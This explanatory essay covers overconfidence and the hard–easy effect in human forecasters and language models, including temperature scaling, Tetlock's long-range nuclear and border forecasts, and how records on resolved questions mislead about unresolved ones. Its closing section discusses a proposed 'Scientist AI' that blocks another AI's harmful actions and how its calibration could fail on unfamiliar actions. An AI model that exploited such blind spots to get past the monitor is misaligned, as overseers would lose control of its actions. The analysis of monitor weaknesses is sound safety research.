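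It is unclear why the method works. Xu and colleagues suspect that producing an answer dominates the model's reasoning, so the model defaults to a typical level of confidence. The newer models in Akimitsu's study also rated problems without solving them, and their ratings predicted success poorly. The two results may be compatible, because Akimitsu's problems were all at graduate level, whereas Xu and colleagues compared high-school questions with expert ones. A model's ratings might distinguish expert questions from easier ones without predicting which of several similar problems it will get wrong.

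### Recalibrating with a single number

Someone with access to a model's internal probabilities can also correct them after training. A common method is temperature scaling. The model calculates a score $z_i$ for each possible answer, and the researcher divides all the scores by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

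A temperature $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The researcher chooses the $\tau$ that gives the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out that this improves calibration without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

When there are two possible answers, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. Suppose that answers given with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time on a hard test and 95% of the time on an easy one. If a researcher sets the temperature using the hard test, the corrected confidence for those answers will match their accuracy on that test. On the easy test, the same correction will raise underconfidence from 5 points to 20. This is much like Ferrell's account of training, in which people move all their cut-offs once and then leave them in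 place.

A researcher will not notice this problem if the questions used to set the temperature are as hard as those used to test it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, both sets of 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA. Using different temperatures for hard and easy questions would help only if the researcher could tell whether a new question was hard or easy.

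A model's own uncertainty may not be enough to tell easy problems from hard ones. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Correct attempts reliably had lower entropy than incorrect ones on easy and medium mathematics problems, but not on hard ones. Low entropy could therefore mean that the problem was easy or that the model was confidently making a mistake on a hard one. The paper illustrates this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and larger models may behave differently.

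## What the effect predicts for difficult questions that rarely get resolved

Feedback, training and temperature scaling all depend on questions with known answers. But people often want probabilities for questions that nobody will be able to answer for decades, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war this century. The hard–easy effect suggests that judges are too confident in their answers to these questions, because unresolved questions are harder than resolved ones and judges are more overconfident on harder questions.

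Both premises are uncertain, and the conclusion doesn't strictly follow from them. A judge who is 15 points underconfident on resolved questions could shift 10 points toward overconfidence on unresolved ones and still be 5 points underconfident.

### Are unresolved questions harder?

Asking about the future doesn't seem to affect calibration in itself. Fischhoff and MacGregor found in 1982 that people were about as well calibrated on predictions as on equally hard factual questions. Perceptronics mentions one small difference: more people than usual never claimed to be certain, and these people were somewhat less overconfident than their knowledge would explain. If forecasts are more overconfident than answers to factual questions, it is probably because the questions are harder.

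Events further in the future are harder to forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events up to five years away. Both specialists and non-specialists were less accurate about more distant events, and how quickly their accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

A few of the questions in that project looked much further ahead, and researchers could not score them all until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 forecasters did the same in 1997 and also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions.

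The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Forecasts on the right side of 50%, specialists | 96% | 90% |
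| Forecasts on the right side of 50%, others | 94% | 89% |
| Increase in Brier score from 5 to 25 years ahead | about 0.04 | about 0.10 |
| Average forecast of change | too high | too low |

Forecasters made larger errors at longer range, but this does not mean they were more overconfident. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into a calibration part and a part that depends on how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. Over all three horizons together, almost all the error came from the second part. The calibration part was only 0.002 or 0.003 in both subjects, equivalent to a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

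Comparing the two subjects shows the hard–easy pattern. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, more than nine in ten favoured no change, so a forecaster who overestimated the risk of change was usually underconfident. Forecasters were therefore underconfident about nuclear status, the easier subject, and overconfident about borders, the harder one. But the pattern did not clearly appear across horizons. Forecasters underestimated border changes at all three horizons, and the error was statistically significant only at five years, the shortest.

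These data are too rough to settle the matter. The scale went up in steps of 10 points, and the researchers told people to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all forecasts were zero. This rounding would lower the border forecasts, perhaps most at five years, when the risks were smallest. People also spent only about a minute on each country.

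The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and avoided questions they considered hopeless, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years. The results may therefore not apply to the hardest open questions.

Questions can also stay open for reasons other than difficulty. Iceland will almost certainly not have nuclear weapons in 2097, but nobody can confirm this yet. A match between two equal teams is very hard to predict but is over within hours. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that some forecasts are too imprecise to check, and that for others the data are secret, unreliable or no longer available. One of its examples is a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Whether such a forecast counts as correct depends on how much error is allowed,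 and allowing more makes the question easier, as in LifeEval.

People can also disagree about an outcome after the deadline has passed. Tetlock and colleagues counted the border between China and India as unchanged over 25 years. Counting it as changed would have raised the Brier score for 25-year border forecasts from 0.15 to 0.17.

Questions that are open because their deadline is far away are probably harder on average than similar questions with a near deadline. There is much less reason to expect extra difficulty if a question is open because its wording is vague or the relevant data are secret.

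### How a good record can mislead

If unresolved questions are harder than resolved ones, correcting a judge's confidence using resolved questions can worsen its calibration on unresolved ones. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in every answer, and is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. If easy questions make up 80% of resolved questions but only 20% of unresolved ones, the judge is right on 89% of resolved questions and 71% of unresolved ones. Raising its confidence to 89% to match the resolved questions would therefore increase its overconfidence on unresolved ones from 9 percentage points to 18.

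| | Resolved questions | Unresolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 89% | 71% |
| Overconfidence score when the judge says 80% | −9 points | +9 points |
| Overconfidence score when the judge says 89% | 0 | +18 points |

Anyone who checks the judge's record will find 9 points of underconfidence and may advise the judge to say 89% instead. This removes the error on the resolved questions but doubles the error on the unresolved ones. If the two groups are the same size, the judge was calibrated overall before the correction and is 9 points overconfident after it.

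People who use forecasts may make a similar correction. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a weather forecaster whose 30% forecasts of rain are followed by rain only 20% of the time, and suggests that it might be best to treat the next 30% forecast as 20%. This is sensible if the next forecast is like the earlier ones, but riskier if it concerns a kind of question that rarely gets resolved.

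The error is smaller if the judge partly adjusts for difficulty. Let $A$ be accuracy, $O$ the overconfidence score, and $b$ the size of the hard–easy slope without its minus sign. If the slope is the same for both kinds of question,

$$O_{\text{unresolved}} = O_{\text{resolved}} + b\,(A_{\text{resolved}} - A_{\text{unresolved}}).$$

The judge in the table has a slope of 1, so the 18-point difference in accuracy becomes an 18-point difference in overconfidence. A judge who said 85% on easy questions and 75% on hard ones would have a slope of about 0.67. That judge would be 6 points underconfident on the resolved questions and 6 points overconfident on the others.

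A more careful check would separate the resolved questions by difficulty. Even if only 100 of 500 resolved questions were hard, the judge's 15 points of overconfidence on them would probably be visible, because luck would typically change accuracy on 100 questions by only about 5 points. But whoever ran the check would have to decide which questions were hard without using the judge's results, and assume that the hard questions that got resolved are like the hard ones that didn't.

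*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a calibration curve can be used to correct every forecast with a single rule. Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely outcomes will happen. Each has a probability of 10%, so the chance that it will be one of the first eight is 80%. A rule that changes every 80% to 89% would get this probability wrong.

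A record can also mislead when the questions are equally difficult, because some questions can resolve early in only one direction. Imagine 100 unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening in any year. A forecaster correctly gives each one a 63% chance of happening at least once in the next 100 years. After 25 years, about 22 have happened. Those are the only resolved questions, and all resolved yes, so the forecaster looks 37 points underconfident. About 53% of the other disasters will happen in the remaining 75 years, so the original forecast is 10 points too high for the questions still open.

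This produces underconfidence on resolved questions and overconfidence on unresolved ones even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring only groups of questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the answers turned out to be. Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year forecasts meet this condition.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the hard–easy effect agree fairly well about ordinary tests, but make different predictions for unresolved questions.

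Ferrell's model of fixed cut-offs supports the inference most directly. If a judge keeps the same cut-offs when questions get harder, their confidence will fall too little. The model predicts no overconfidence if the cut-offs were already strict enough for the harder questions, or if the judge recognises the difficulty and fully adjusts them.

The long-range forecasts contain a similar failure to adjust. If an event has probability $f$ in one five-year period and the risk stays constant, its probability over $T$ periods is

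$$P = 1 - (1-f)^T.$$

Someone who gives a border change a 10% chance within five years should therefore give it 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose less than this. Someone who went from 10% to only 25%, for example, would be 75% confident that the border would stay the same for 25 years, when their own five-year forecast implied 59%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the forecasters stayed too close to their first estimate. They acknowledge that the formula would be the wrong standard if the risks changed over time, but doubt that such changes explain the result for 1997 to 2022. The forecasters generally overestimated the risk that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, so raising their estimates too slowly may have brought their later forecasts closer to the truth.

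On Griffin and Tversky's account, people are most overconfident when a question comes with a vivid story but little solid evidence. Many questions about the distant future are like this. But some unresolved questions, such as whether Asia will have more people than Europe in 2060, have a lot of unexciting evidence behind them. Their account gives no reason to expect overconfidence on these questions, and people might even be underconfident.

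Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory could even predict less overconfidence on unresolved questions than on quiz questions. Nobody can choose a question for its surprising answer when the answer is unknown, and they used this to explain why people were better calibrated on basketball games. Someone with no useful cue about the distant future should also realise that they are guessing, like the judge in the football example who compared unfamiliar cities.

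However, the theory assumes that people have learned from experience how reliable their cues are. People get little of that experience with questions that rarely get resolved, so they have to rely on cues that worked for similar questions. A specialist who learned during the Cold War which countries tend to seek nuclear weapons may be overconfident if those signs became less reliable afterwards. The theory predicts overconfidence when old cues become less reliable without people noticing, but not when a question is hard because there are no good cues.

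If the effect comes from noise, the prediction depends on which measurement is noisy. Luck in measuring accuracy doesn't affect unresolved questions, because it creates a hard–easy effect only when researchers use the answers to decide which questions are hard. Random errors in reporting confidence do affect them. On a scale from 50% to 100%, these errors raise the average report of someone who is only guessing. But on a scale from 0% to 100%, they also raise the forecasts of someone who privately thinks an event is almost impossible, so that person overestimates the risk and is underconfident that the event won't happen. This could partly explain the high forecasts for nuclear status, although rounding down to zero would have lowered them.

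Moore and Healy's rational judge is overconfident only when the questions are harder than the judge expected. Suppose a judge who usually gets 80% right faces questions on which they will get 60% right. Their impression while answering is accurate on average but noisy, so they weight it equally with their usual accuracy and estimate 70%, which is 10 points too high. They would not be overconfident if they had expected 60%, and if they had expected 50% they would estimate 55% and be underconfident. Harder unresolved questions should therefore make the judge overconfident only if the judge doesn't expect the added difficulty.

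A rational judge cannot use the hard–easy effect to correct themselves in advance. Dawid shows, in a theory that allows for feedback along the way, that a judge whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory expects to be well calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein show that without feedback, this expectation fails when the judge doesn't know how hard the whole set of questions is. Such a judge may know that their confidence is wrong, but not in which direction. An outsider who knows that the set is hard can predict that the judge will be overconfident.

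### How much overconfidence to expect

The table uses each measured slope to estimate roughly how much overconfidence would increase if accuracy were 20 points lower on unresolved questions than on resolved ones. The ranges for people come from the 95% confidence intervals in the 2000 review by Juslin and colleagues. The ranges for models come from the lowest and highest slopes of individual models in the LifeEval test by Michael and colleagues.

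| Source of the slope | Size of slope | Added overconfidence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, selected questions | 0.72 | 14 points | 12 to 16 |
| People, representative questions, corrected for errors in measured accuracy | 0.42 | 8 points | 3 to 14 |
| People, representative questions, also corrected for the ends of the scale | 0.20 | 4 points | −1 to 9 |
| Chat models | 0.732 | 15 points | 4 to 20 |
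| Reasoning models | 0.168 | 3 points | 1 to 7 |

The slope of 0.20 is the most relevant to whether people's private opinions are biased. The slope of 0.42 is a better guide for someone who has to rely on a stated probability, because reporting errors affect them too, whatever the cause. The slope of 0.72 probably exaggerates the effect for forecasts, because it includes the effects of luck and misleading quiz questions.

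The judge's initial accuracy also matters. On the 2000 review's fitted line for selected questions, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% takes a judge from about 9 points of underconfidence to about 6 points of overconfidence. A fall from 70% to 50% takes them from about 6 points of overconfidence to about 20. The two shifts are about the same size, but only the first judge would conclude from their record on the easier questions that they should be more confident.

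Extrapolating from these slopes to open questions is risky. Each point in the 2000 review represents a different group of people, so the slopes describe differences between studies rather than what happens when one person moves from easy questions to hard ones. The studies also covered general knowledge in the half-range format, whereas long-range forecasts are often about rare events. The slopes for models come from a single task, and some of the best results may depend on memorised life tables. The 20-point fall is also an assumption, because nobody knows how accurate answers to unresolved questions are.

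Many open questions also ask for a quantity or a date instead of a choice between two answers. People are often overconfident about these for reasons the slopes don't cover. Perceptronics reports that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside them. This is a reason to expect overconfidence about unresolved quantities even if they are no harder than resolved ones.

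### Judging difficulty without the answers

To use any of these estimates, someone has to know how hard the unresolved questions are. Researchers usually measure difficulty by accuracy, which they can't calculate without the answers.

A judge's average confidence can be measured before the questions are resolved, but it is a poor substitute for accuracy. People who are only 60% confident about a set of unresolved questions may have recognised the difficulty and adjusted for it.

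LifeEval avoids the problem because life tables give the probability of each answer. Insurers and weather forecasters can estimate similar probabilities when they have long records of comparable cases. Without such records, the main substitutes for accuracy as a measure of difficulty are how far ahead the question looks, how much judges disagree, and how difficult they rate the question.

Of the things that make a question difficult, the time horizon is the easiest to observe. Tetlock and colleagues found that errors grew with the time horizon for questions about both borders and nuclear status, but two and a half times as fast for borders. A 25-year question in one subject may therefore be easier than a 10-year question in another.

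Beyond some point, lengthening the horizon can make a question easier. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who says that it won't happen within five years has a 95% chance of being right. The question is hardest at about 69 years, when the event is as likely as not to have happened. At about 300 years, someone who says that it will happen has a 95% chance of being right.

Disagreement between judges has a different weakness, as the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show. The table shows their average probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

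| Years ahead | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in nuclear proliferation | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The two groups differed by 8 points at ten years but by only 1 or 2 points at 50 and 100 years. The groups may have agreed more closely on the longer-range questions because both had little evidence, so the smaller gap doesn't show that those questions were easier.

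Forecasters also disagreed because of their general outlook. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war at every horizon, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.55 at ten years to 0.77 at 100. Random differences in how people use numbers also cause disagreement. Tetlock and colleagues found signs of this when they compared ways of combining forecasts. A method designed for forecasters who have different information did best at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging did slightly better at 25. They suggest that the disagreement at 25 years may have been largely noise. Disagreement can therefore reflect different theories or careless reporting as well as difficulty.

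The specialists' better record on nuclear war is weak evidence for trusting them over the others, because it depends on a single outcome. Their average Brier score up to 2022 was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. If a nuclear war had happened between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Choosing between the groups would also hardly change the forecast for 2097, since they gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years.

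In the available tests, judges' own ratings of difficulty have been poor predictors of their performance. Yates (1982) found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were only minimally related to the quality of their forecasts. In Akimitsu's experiment on economics problems, models' difficulty ratings predicted accuracy weakly, and the irrelevant passage did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy. Ratings would be least useful when something misleads the judge without making the question feel harder.

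Asking a model the same question several times does not solve this. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage made models less accurate, but their answers over five attempts remained about as consistent as before. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Reasoning models changed their answers more, so asking them a question repeatedly may give more warning that an answer is wrong.

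Models do better when the difficulty is stated in the question. In LifeEval, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. A strong correlation means that a model's confidence can be used to rank questions by difficulty, even if the confidence levels are wrong. It is not clear that reasoning models could do the same for open questions, which do not come with a permitted error in years or a published table of probabilities.

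These problems matter for proposals that rely on an AI system's probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions instead of pursuing goals. One use would be to estimate the probability that another AI's planned action would cause serious harm, and to block the action if that probability was too high.

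Some of these questions would never get resolved, because nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmful. The record would include only actions the system had allowed, many of them probably routine. A system that was well calibrated on those could still be overconfident about unfamiliar actions, like the judge whose resolved questions were mostly easy.

Bengio and colleagues want the system to consider several competing explanations of the evidence and account for its uncertainty about which is right. This should help with the overconfidence that comes from relying on one persuasive theory. But even Moore and Healy's rational judge is overconfident on questions that are harder than expected, so the system would also need to anticipate well which actions are hard to assess. Its developers could test this on difficult cases with known outcomes that they had excluded from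 its training, provided those cases resembled the actions it would later judge.
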